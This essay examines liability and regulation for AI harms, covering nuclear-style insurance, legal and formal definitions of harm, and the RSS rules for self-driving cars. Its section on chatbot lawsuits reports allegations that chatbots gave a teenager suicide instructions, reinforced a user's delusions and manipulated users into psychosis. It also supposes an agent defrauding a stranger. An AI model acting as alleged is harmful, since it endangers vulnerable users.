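For the delivery robots, most of these considerations favour liability. The company can pay for a broken wrist, and the pedestrian knows that a robot hit her. For an AI catastrophe, the considerations conflict. Developers' better knowledge of their models favours liability, but their inability to pay for a trillion dollars of harm counts against it. Administrative costs hardly matter when the possible harm is so large.

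Lawmakers can use both liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that neither alone produces the right amount of safety, because regulators know too little about the risks and companies expect to avoid paying some of the damages. In his later article on judgment-proof defendants, he suggested that a combination of policies would probably work best.

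Ramakrishnan has come to put more weight on regulation. In September 2024 he suggested in a newspaper article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, that detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and people understood little about AI safety. In his 2026 article, he writes that such capabilities are now emerging and calls regulation before harm occurs "urgently required". He wants the law to make developers investigate and reduce the risks they create, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. Besides the problem of insolvency, he worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from studying those risks.

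Four months before the newspaper article, he and his co-authors van der Merwe and Anderljung had written that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to choose between them, so this was less of a reversal than it may look. He mainly changed his view of how soon regulation was needed.

### The example of nuclear power

Nuclear power is the obvious comparison for AI, because a single accident could cost more than a plant's owner could pay. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cover the public's claims for injury and property damage from accidents at commercial plants. The act encouraged private investment by capping what a plant's operator could owe.

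Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors taking part, the shared layer comes to about $15 billion and the total to about $15.5 billion, close to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figure of more than $16 billion. Victims of a worse accident would get more only if Congress approved it.

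This arrangement gives victims access to far more money than one operator could probably provide, but it does little to make an operator careful. Because the charge is the same for all 95 reactors, the one that caused the accident is charged only about one cent for each dollar of damage above the first $500 million, and nothing above the cap. Its owner would also lose an expensive reactor, which is a strong reason to avoid accidents, but that loss does not grow with the number of neighbours harmed.

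The government therefore relies on detailed safety rules, which Congress strengthened in 1974, rather than on the fear of damages to keep reactors safe. Weil agrees that nuclear power has been much safer than coal or gas and about as safe as wind and solar, though he thinks the combination of rules and capped liability has almost entirely stifled the industry. This record gives the critics of liability some support by showing that a dangerous industry can be safe even when the threat of damages gives it little incentive to be. It also suggests that regulation is likely to be expensive.

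Removing the cap on liability would not give an operator more money to pay victims. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million whose plant could do $1 billion of harm. Even with unlimited liability, the utility could lose only $200 million, the same as if the law capped its liability at that amount. Somebody else would have to pay the other $800 million for the victims to be fully compensated.

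Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that private insurers can cover part of the cost of a nuclear accident, but the state often has to cover losses above their limits. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for AI companies, since AI less clearly provides a public good than vaccines or renewable energy do. A government promise to pay would help victims, but it would not give the developer any more incentive to prevent harm.

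Weil draws a different lesson from nuclear power. He thinks capping liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, whereas he wants it to prevent catastrophes. He points out that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so a regulator can write rules that require it. He believes no rules for advanced AI could ensure safety except a global ban on models above some level of capability.

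### What regulators would have to decide

Defenders of liability can reply that regulators have to make value judgments too. To decide whether to require the $1 billion precaution, a regulator has to weigh the lives it might save against the money and any useful research it would prevent. So regulation doesn't avoid the disputes about reasonable care. But a regulator can at least make a disputed judgment before anyone takes the risk, so the reply doesn't answer any of the four arguments about catastrophe.

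The other reply is that regulators may act on poor information. Van der Merwe and colleagues say regulators may fall behind the technology, know less than the companies they oversee, and be influenced by them. They think companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency. Shavell adds that a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it may still do too much of a risky activity.

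This reply is strongest against the argument from insolvency. Even a judgment-proof developer will take some precautions, and it may know of cheap ones that no official has heard of. In the earlier example, it would pay up to $100 million to halve the risk. A regulator that banned the wrong things could conceivably do worse than this weak incentive. But a regulator could see that a $1 billion precaution was worth requiring without knowing everything the developer knows.

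Regulators' poor information also weakens the argument about learning. Like courts, they learn a lot from accidents, and neither has any experience of human extinction. But regulators can order tests and stop a release based on the results, whereas a court hearing a claim for damages has to wait until someone is hurt.

The reply doesn't work for a disaster after which nobody would be left to sue. A badly informed regulator might still prevent it, but damages that no court could award give a developer no reason to be careful.

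It also doesn't answer the argument from irreversible loss, which gives an unsure regulator some reason to err towards caution. She can approve a wrongly delayed model next year, but she can't undo a catastrophe caused by one she wrongly approved. But delay can also do irreversible harm, because some patients may die waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to discover.

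## Whether harm can be defined without deciding what is good for people

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide how careful a company was, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm. If people with very different values could agree on what harm is, supporters of the liability proposal would have at least one neutral starting point.

### Harm in both directions

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase discussed *Sturges v. Bridgman*, an English case from 1879. A London confectioner had pounded his ingredients in large mortars for more than twenty years. The doctor next door then built a consulting room against the wall of the confectioner's kitchen and found that the noise made it hard to listen to his patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop.

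Coase pointed out that stopping the noise harmed the confectioner, although it seems natural to say that the confectioner was the one harming the doctor. He added that neither man would have had a problem if the other had been somewhere else. He called harm "reciprocal" in this sense, which differs from Fletcher's idea of people imposing similar risks on each other. On Coase's view, a court can't simply forbid harm, because either ruling leaves somebody worse off.

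Coase added that if the two men could bargain at no cost, the ruling wouldn't affect how much noise there was. Suppose quiet is worth £100 a year to the doctor and the mortars are worth £60 a year to the confectioner. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the mortars stop. If the confectioner has a right to pound, the doctor will pay him between £60 and £100 a year to stop. The consulting room is quiet in both cases, but the ruling determines which man bears the cost. Thousands of pedestrians can't each negotiate with a robot company, so a ruling on robots would usually affect the robots' behaviour too.

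Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed built on this in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). They called an interest that the law protects an "entitlement", and argued that lawmakers must first decide who gets it, since otherwise the stronger party will win. Lawmakers can then decide how to protect it. Under a "property rule", anyone who wants to interfere with the entitlement must first get its holder's consent. Under a "liability rule", they can interfere without consent if they pay an amount that a court sets.

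Strict liability is a liability rule, so it can apply only after someone has assigned the entitlements. Calabresi and Melamed thought lawmakers assign them partly for efficiency, partly to distribute wealth as they prefer, and partly for other reasons of justice. People with different values will disagree about all of these.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein rejected Coase's symmetry in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973). He argued that when one person hits another, we can see who did what to whom without weighing anybody's interests. This is persuasive when a robot breaks a pedestrian's wrist, since hardly anyone would say that the pedestrian harmed the company by being in the way. It is less helpful with a chatbot, because the user starts the conversation, the model replies, and there is no physical contact between them.

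### Losses that American law leaves out

American courts protect people's bodies and property against carelessness in general, but protect other interests only in particular circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls some of the resulting gaps "remedial black holes". Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep his online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. The stranger will probably have no negligence claim against the developer, even if it was careless in releasing the agent. Her loss is a "pure economic loss", meaning a loss of money that doesn't follow from an injury or damaged property. A careless defendant usually owes nothing for such a loss unless it had a contract or some other special relationship with the victim.

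Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market, and somebody loses money by following its advice. The trader owes nothing, even if he could have foreseen the loss. Most people would see a developer whose agent commits fraud very differently, but the usual rule treats the two alike.

A second gap concerns distress. Suppose a chatbot has sexualized conversations with a child, who suffers severe emotional harm. Courts award damages for carelessly caused distress only in narrow situations, such as when the victim was in physical danger or saw a close relative killed, and neither applies to a child alone with a phone. A similar problem arises if a shop's AI security system locks in an innocent customer. Detaining her deliberately could be a legal wrong, but courts mostly don't recognize a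 duty to avoid detaining people carelessly.

These limits reflect old judgments about which losses matter. The legal scholars Martha Chamallas and Jennifer Wriggins argue in *The Measure of Injury* (2010) that courts have ranked physical injury and property above emotional harm and relationships, and that this has worked against women. In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway Co.* (1896), for example, a team of horses nearly ran into a pregnant woman who was waiting to board a streetcar. The horses didn't touch her, but she miscarried from the shock. New York's highest court refused her damages, partly because it feared a flood of similar claims. The state kept this rule until 1961.

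Ramakrishnan cites a more recent case from New Jersey, where a court held that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians who suffered distress after eating its meat-filled food. Someone who eats meat would not have suffered from the same meal, so whether the meal was harmful depends on what the person eating it cares about.

Ramakrishnan wants judges to fill the gaps, but thinks a general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, some users grieved as if they had lost a friend, and such a duty might let them sue. A general duty to avoid enabling fraud would also be too broad, because a programmer who taught a teenager to code might face a lawsuit if he later used the skill to steal. Ramakrishnan instead proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person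 did them. The defrauded stranger would then have a claim, and so might the child, but the grieving users would not.

This seems a sensible place to draw the line. However, he defends it partly on the grounds that a large majority of people would probably recognize such a moral duty. That is a good reason for a court to adopt it, but it relies on shared values.

### Pricing a life by its earnings

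Even when everyone agrees that someone was harmed, a court has to measure the harm. Much of the award for a death or a disabling injury replaces income that the victim would have earned, so the same injury can cost a defendant far more if the victim is a surgeon than if she is a cleaner. A child has no earnings record, so experts estimate future earnings from statistics. Chamallas and Wriggins criticize American courts for accepting estimates from tables that separate people by race and sex. Women and Black Americans have earned less on average, so these tables reduce the damages for injuring a girl or a Black child and carry the effects of past discrimination into future awards.

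Some judges and legislators have barred this. In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (2015), a landlord's side wanted to argue that a child had been unlikely to get a higher degree because he was Hispanic, and that lead poisoning had therefore cost him less in lost earnings. The federal judge in Brooklyn refused to allow it. Since 2020 California has banned reducing damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. Courts can still use earnings themselves, so a company that trained its robots only to minimize damages could have a reason to make them drive more carefully near a law firm than near a retirement home. Legislators could instead put the same price on every life, which many people would find fairer, but that would also be a moral choice.

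### Two mathematical definitions

Some computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, begin with a common idea in philosophy, that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To turn this into a calculation, they need a model of what causes what and two other inputs. One is a utility function (U), which scores how good each outcome is for the person. The other is a default action, to compare with what actually happened. In simple cases the harm is then:

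harm = max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))

The "max" means harm is never below zero. If the person would have done no better under the default, the action did her no harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have recovered without it.

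If survival scores 1, death scores 0 and the default is to do nothing, the definition agrees with the doctors. Treatment 1 does no harm. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, but 10 of those would have died of the disease, so it harms the other 10. Using the same model of the disease, one can work out what happens with other defaults. Each figure below is the number of deaths per 100 patients that count as harm:

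| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

Suppose treatment 2 is the usual practice and becomes the default. Treatment 1 now harms 16 patients in 100, because 20 die and 16 of them would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms nobody. The drugs, patients and death rates have not changed, but the treatment that looked harmless now looks harmful, and vice versa.

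The first row shows how the default can stand in for a legal duty. Richens and colleagues imagine a bystander who doesn't treat a patient, and the patient dies. Nobody expects a bystander to treat people, so the default is to do nothing and the bystander did no harm. For a doctor who should have given treatment 1 but did nothing, the default is treatment 1. If 100 such patients go untreated and 50 die, 30 of those deaths count as harm. Somebody had to decide that doctors owe patients treatment and bystanders don't before anyone could calculate the harm.

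Richens and colleagues accept that the definition doesn't specify the default. They compare choosing a default to choosing the control group in a drug trial, since a drug's effectiveness can only be judged against an alternative. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a researcher can report results against several control groups, while a court has to pick one comparison to decide whether to order somebody to pay.

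Even with a default in place, the causal facts sometimes don't determine whether an action was harmful. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which happens to prevent a second thief from taking two. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him from death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, since each action does something bad to the victim and prevents something worse. Yet the thief seems to have harmed Bob, while the shooter arguably did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues get these answers by leaving the second theft out of the first calculation and including the death by torture in the second, according to which kind of harm seems morally relevant.

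Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and causes her to be worse off than an alternative would have. They give the example of a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. The waiter loses the same money wherever this happens, but the default varies by country. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is his well-being with a tip, so the customer harms him. In European countries where waiters don't expect a tip, the default is his well-being without one, so the customer doesn't harm him.

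Their example of a self-driving car is closer to what courts may have to decide. The car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert Bob, its driver. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than a collision would have. On a scale where the collision scores 0 and no injury scores 1, hitting the fence scores 0.5. If the default is that Bob arrives unhurt, his outcome is below it and the car harmed him. If a driver in an emergency can expect only to be spared the worst, the default is 0.5 and the car did not harm him.

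The manufacturer can also say that the car was right to harm Bob because doing nothing would have hurt him more. Bob replies that it should have alerted him, since he could have steered around the obstacle. Beckers and colleagues show that he and the manufacturer are using different lists of what the car could have done. The researchers say their definition is meant only to make clear what people disagree about, not to resolve such disputes. In another example, an AI system overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital compares it with the results of using the system for everyone, which are better overall than human doctors' results.

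The two groups also criticized each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues objected that if the default is the standard treatment, a doctor who gives it to a patient with a rare and terrible allergy counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues answered that "no treatment" is the right default for that question. That default gives the sensible verdict, but only because they chose it already knowing what the verdict should be.

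The default has much the same function as an entitlement in Calabresi and Melamed's scheme, and the utility function is an explicit account of what is good for people. It may not even be clear whose opinion of what is good to use. Beckers and colleagues mention a parent who refuses to give a child ice cream. The child thinks this makes her worse off, and the parent does not. A court faces a more serious version of this disagreement when a teenager loves talking to a chatbot and his parents think it is ruining his life.

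### The chatbot lawsuits

Most of the prominent lawsuits against chatbot companies followed a death. The parties agree that the death was a harm, but dispute whether the product was defective and whether it caused the death.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The trial court ruled in 2025 that she could treat the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in its design, not about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The two are hard to separate because a chatbot's design affects its users mainly through its words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether her complaints were about design or ideas.

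Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide at 16, calling ChatGPT "a defective product" that had given him detailed instructions. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI denied ChatGPT had caused his death and said his own misuse had at least contributed to it. The company also pointed out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way its makers had programmed it to act. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* noted that wrongful-death claims against OpenAI were still unproven in October 2026.

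In a suit from October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, object to his philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he first asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. His family says that over three months the chatbot led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism, and presented suicide in a harmful way. Many parents would be pleased if a teacher introduced their son to Nietzsche, so to find these conversations defective, a jury would need some view of how one should discuss death with a 15-year-old. Such a view matters much less to the family's further claim that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life and it alerted nobody.

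Other cases depend on whose interests a developer has to protect. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. His estate and hers sued separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's case in April 2026. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

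In two further suits, neither involving a death, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Psychosis is a recognized illness, so few people would deny that causing it is harmful, but American limits on claims for mental harm may make these suits harder to win than those about deaths.

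The attorneys general of eight states went further on 14 October 2026, each suing OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They mainly accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. This partly avoids the problem of defining harm, because deceiving customers can break consumer protection law even if nobody can prove an injury. The states also argue that OpenAI has created a public nuisance by exposing residents to health and safety risks (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026).

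Some of the alleged effects are much more disputable than a death. Mint lists claims that ChatGPT could undermine critical thinking and encourage unhealthy relationships. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida had made a similar claim in June, that users "have lost critical thinking skills". Someone who lets a chatbot do her reasoning might have lost something important, or might have made the same trade as people who stopped doing long division when they bought calculators. It is just as hard to say when a relationship with a chatbot is unhealthy without some idea of what friendship is for.

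The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the court to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who granted this would have to decide which values count as human values and what would show that a model is aligned with them, and liability was supposed to make those decisions unnecessary. The suits are less than two months old, and the states have yet to prove their allegations. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

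### What counts as damage in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lists the kinds of harm that can trigger liability. It makes producers strictly liable for defective software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The list includes death, personal injury (including medically recognized damage to psychological health) and damage to property, except property that people use only for professional purposes. It also includes destroyed or corrupted data, but not data that people use professionally, even if they also use it privately. The directive's preamble says that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves.

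This is more generous than American negligence law on mental illness, but it can still produce odd results. If a defective AI assistant deletes a woman's family photographs, she can claim under the directive. If it sends her savings to a fraudster, she probably can't, although she may have a claim under her own country's law. A person with psychosis could claim, but a pedestrian whom the robots had merely frightened could not.

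If the law asks whether a condition is medically recognized, judges can leave the answer to doctors. But doctors also rely on ideas about how people ought to live when they decide what is a disorder, and those ideas change. American psychiatrists officially classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. The directive's test for a defect also leaves room for judgment. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is "entitled to expect", so a court may have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect.

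The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped claimants who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. The directive would have covered any kind of loss that national law already compensated, which could include discrimination by a hiring system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant rejected by a biased AI system therefore has to rely on discrimination law and the existing rules of proof.

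### How far the agreed harms reach

Defenders of liability can answer that nobody needs a theory of the good life to see that death, injury and theft are harms. Hart made the related argument in *The Concept of Law* that any society that lasts will have rules against violence and some protection for property, because human bodies are easy to injure and the things people need are scarce.

This answer is right about many harms, including the pedestrian's broken wrist and a virus that kills a million people. People can agree that such a virus would be a terrible harm however much they worry about AI catastrophes. The problem with liability in that case is that it may come too late. If supporters limited the proposal to physical injury, they could accept most of this objection and lose little.

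People disagree even about what these harms include. Theft depends on who owns what, and people who oppose theft disagree about whether a company steals from a photographer when it trains a model on her pictures. People who oppose killing also disagree about euthanasia. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, since a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain may have done harm relative to one default but not another.

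The larger limit is that a general-purpose model can affect people in many ways without injuring or stealing from them. It can change what they believe, how much they think for themselves and whom they confide in. If the law counts only death, injury and theft as harm, a developer can make its chatbot as habit-forming as it likes and owe nothing to a user who merely stops seeing his friends. Under a broader definition, a judge or legislator has to decide whether that user is worse off, even if he says he has never been happier.

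## Whether a car can be programmed never to be at fault

Most of the harm cars do comes from running into people and things, and hardly anyone disputes that this is harm. Driving is therefore a favourable test of whether responsibility can replace values. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua described a car that might still be in accidents but would never be to blame for one. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes self-driving technology, and called their proposal Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

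They didn't promise a car that would never be in an accident, because nobody can build one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and could avoid the risk only by staying off the road.

They also doubted that companies could prove a car safe by counting accidents. They put the human record at about one death per million hours of driving, and thought the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. To show that, a company would need roughly a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again whenever it changed the software. Counting has since proved more useful for injuries than for deaths. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without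 a human driver. That distance is only about 0.2% of 30 billion miles.

### Five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. They build it on five common-sense rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way. A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction.
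- Take care where you can't see well.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

They wanted the rules to match how people already understand careful driving, and to be simple enough for engineers to prove that a car follows them. They also wanted the rules to be "useful", meaning the car shouldn't be so cautious that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. For example, a car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to slow down would hardly ever change lanes in heavy traffic. They also thought overly defensive driving would limit how widely companies could deploy the technology, a commercial concern repeated in a follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019).

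### The gap to the car in front

To obey the first rule, a car must leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. The worst case that RSS allows for is that the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is speeding up. The smallest safe gap, with simpler letters than the paper's, is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2m

- d is the gap between the two cars, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.
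- v is the rear car's speed, and w is the front car's speed.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- m is the hardest the front car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car keeps moving while it brakes.

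Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and might accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The gap then depends on how hard the designers assume the rear car will brake:

| Rear car's braking | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Front car's stopping distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
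| 4 m/s² | 10.4 m | 57.8 m | 25.0 m | 43.2 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10.4 m | 38.5 m | 25.0 m | 23.9 m |

If every car in a lane were 5 metres long, about 1,500 cars an hour could pass a given point if they kept exactly the longer gap, and about 2,500 if they kept the shorter one. But the shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s². If worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s², it could hit the front car at about 28 mph after the front car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would allow different values for wet or icy roads, but somebody still has to decide how much tyre wear to plan for.

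### What drivers may assume about each other

The rear car's designers can test its brakes but not those of every car it might follow, so they have to assume a value for m. A high value protects against more of the cars on the road but requires longer gaps. If m were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as already stopped, and with the weaker brakes in the example, the safe gap would grow from 43 metres to 68.

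The choice of m also determines who is to blame. Suppose a child runs out and the front driver brakes at 10 m/s², harder than the 8 assumed for m. The rear car was keeping the 43-metre safe gap and responds in time, but it can't brake harder than 4 m/s² and has no room to swerve, so in the worst case it hits the front car at about 14 mph. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if it broke the rules for responding to danger. The rear car followed those rules, but the front driver broke them by braking harder than the limit, so she is responsible. If the designers had set m at 10, the safe gap would have been 48 metres and the rear car would have been to blame for following too closely.

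Most people would hesitate to blame a driver for braking hard to save a child, and a court wouldn't have to blame her either. Courts can reject an industry's usual practices, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, so a jury could find a car company's assumptions unreasonable even if all its competitors shared them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "being careful" depends on social norms, which change over time and which courts gradually clarify. They argue that regulators should set the numbers, because the numbers determine what drivers may assume about one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates part of RSS into formal logic, similarly treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

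Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone on the road followed the rules, nobody would collide. Their argument starts with one car following another. Before the rear car can hit the one in front, the gap must become unsafe. At that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop, so if it responds as the rules require, there is no collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again, and they extend it to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to prove the same result for one car following another. But both proofs take the limits on braking and acceleration as given, so they can't show that 8 m/s² is reasonable to expect of the driver in front.

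### Accidents the car could have prevented

A car can fulfill all its duties and still hit someone whom a more cautious car would have avoided. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep going at normal speed. If she steps out while the car is still a safe distance away, it must brake. If she steps out later and the car hits her, the car isn't responsible.

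Suppose the pedestrian is a child who runs out when the car is 12 metres away. A car doing 30 mph that responds in half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s² will hit the child at about 22 mph. At 20 mph, it would stop with more than two metres to spare. Many human drivers would slow down on seeing a child playing beside the road, but a company that designed its car only to avoid blame would have no reason to make it do so. Casey predicted that companies would build roughly this kind of car if they were liable only for accidents that were their fault.

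The paper's fifth rule addresses part of this problem by requiring the car to brake or swerve when another road user misbehaves, if it can do so without endangering anyone else. An RSS car therefore can't hit someone just because it has the right of way. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately don't require the car to avoid every accident, since it might then always have to drive extremely slowly. The car has to react to danger once it arises, and much less often has to slow down in case it does. This compromise is sensible, and human drivers make a similar one, but it still limits how much delay is accepted for the sake of a child's safety.

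The fifth rule also doesn't compare one accident with another. If the car can avoid the child only by scraping a parked van, the rule doesn't require it to scrape the van, because that would cause another accident. Nearly everyone would want the car to do it anyway. To require it, a designer would have to add a judgment about which harms are worse, and RSS was supposed to work without one.

A similar choice arises when the child is hidden behind a parked car. RSS lets the moving car assume that hidden pedestrians won't dart out faster than some limit. The higher the limit, the more slowly the car must pass.

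In some accidents, RSS doesn't clearly make anyone responsible. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment to miss a stationary car. The follower can't stop in time and hits the stationary car. The follower was entitled to assume that the car in front would keep a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The car that swerved didn't keep that distance, but it wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can blame it. A court would still have to decide whether somebody owes damages to the people in the stationary car.

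### IEEE 2846

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider when they build safety models. It isn't tied to RSS or any other model. The overview contrasts planning for people who might jump into the road at any moment with planning for behaviour that experience makes foreseeable.

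The standard specifies what kinds of assumption developers should make but doesn't set their values. IEEE (2024) later issued separate guidance on finding suitable values for a particular setting. Certad Hernandez, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used traffic data to measure how other road users moved, and used the results as limits.

Data like these are much better than guesses, but they can't settle which behaviour a car may ignore. If one sudden stop in a thousand were harder than 8 m/s² and one in ten thousand were harder than 9, somebody would still have to decide which figure to plan for. In the earlier example, planning for 9 would add just under three metres to every gap, and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't settle whether the extra protection is worth the lost road space.

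### A responsible company and a standard of driving

British law has combined the two approaches. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, which should make it more likely to be able to pay damages. A public register must record its name, so a victim wouldn't have to search for it the way the matplotlib maintainer had to search for the operator of the agent that attacked him.

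Parliament set a legal standard for safe driving instead of leaving the company to decide what it was. Under the Act, a vehicle drives safely if it meets an "acceptably safe" standard, and the transport secretary must publish a Statement of Safety Principles to help judge this. The principles must be designed to make vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer overall. The government can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer meets the test, even if nobody has been hurt.

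The law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that under a 2018 Act of Parliament, the insurer pays when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. An insurer could therefore owe damages even if the car had followed every rule of RSS, although a court can reduce the award if the victim was careless. The firm doubts that the Act covers the taxis that Uber and the AI company Wayve began running in London in September 2026, because a safety driver supervises them.

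The 2024 Act also lets the government order a company that has broken a regulatory requirement to make amends to road users. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that this covers even "inconvenience" or "annoyance". Britain thus has something close to strict liability for fully self-driving cars and a broad view of what deserves a remedy, but its legislators still wanted to say in advance how the cars should drive.

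### The dispute over the safety principles

The Department for Transport published a draft Statement in June 2026, and the consultation on it has closed. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the department still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version. Until the Statement takes effect, the government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act. It expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027.

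The main disagreement is about how safe the cars should be. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a driver safer than average. The second is close to the aim of RSS. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed beyond that, and the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the government.

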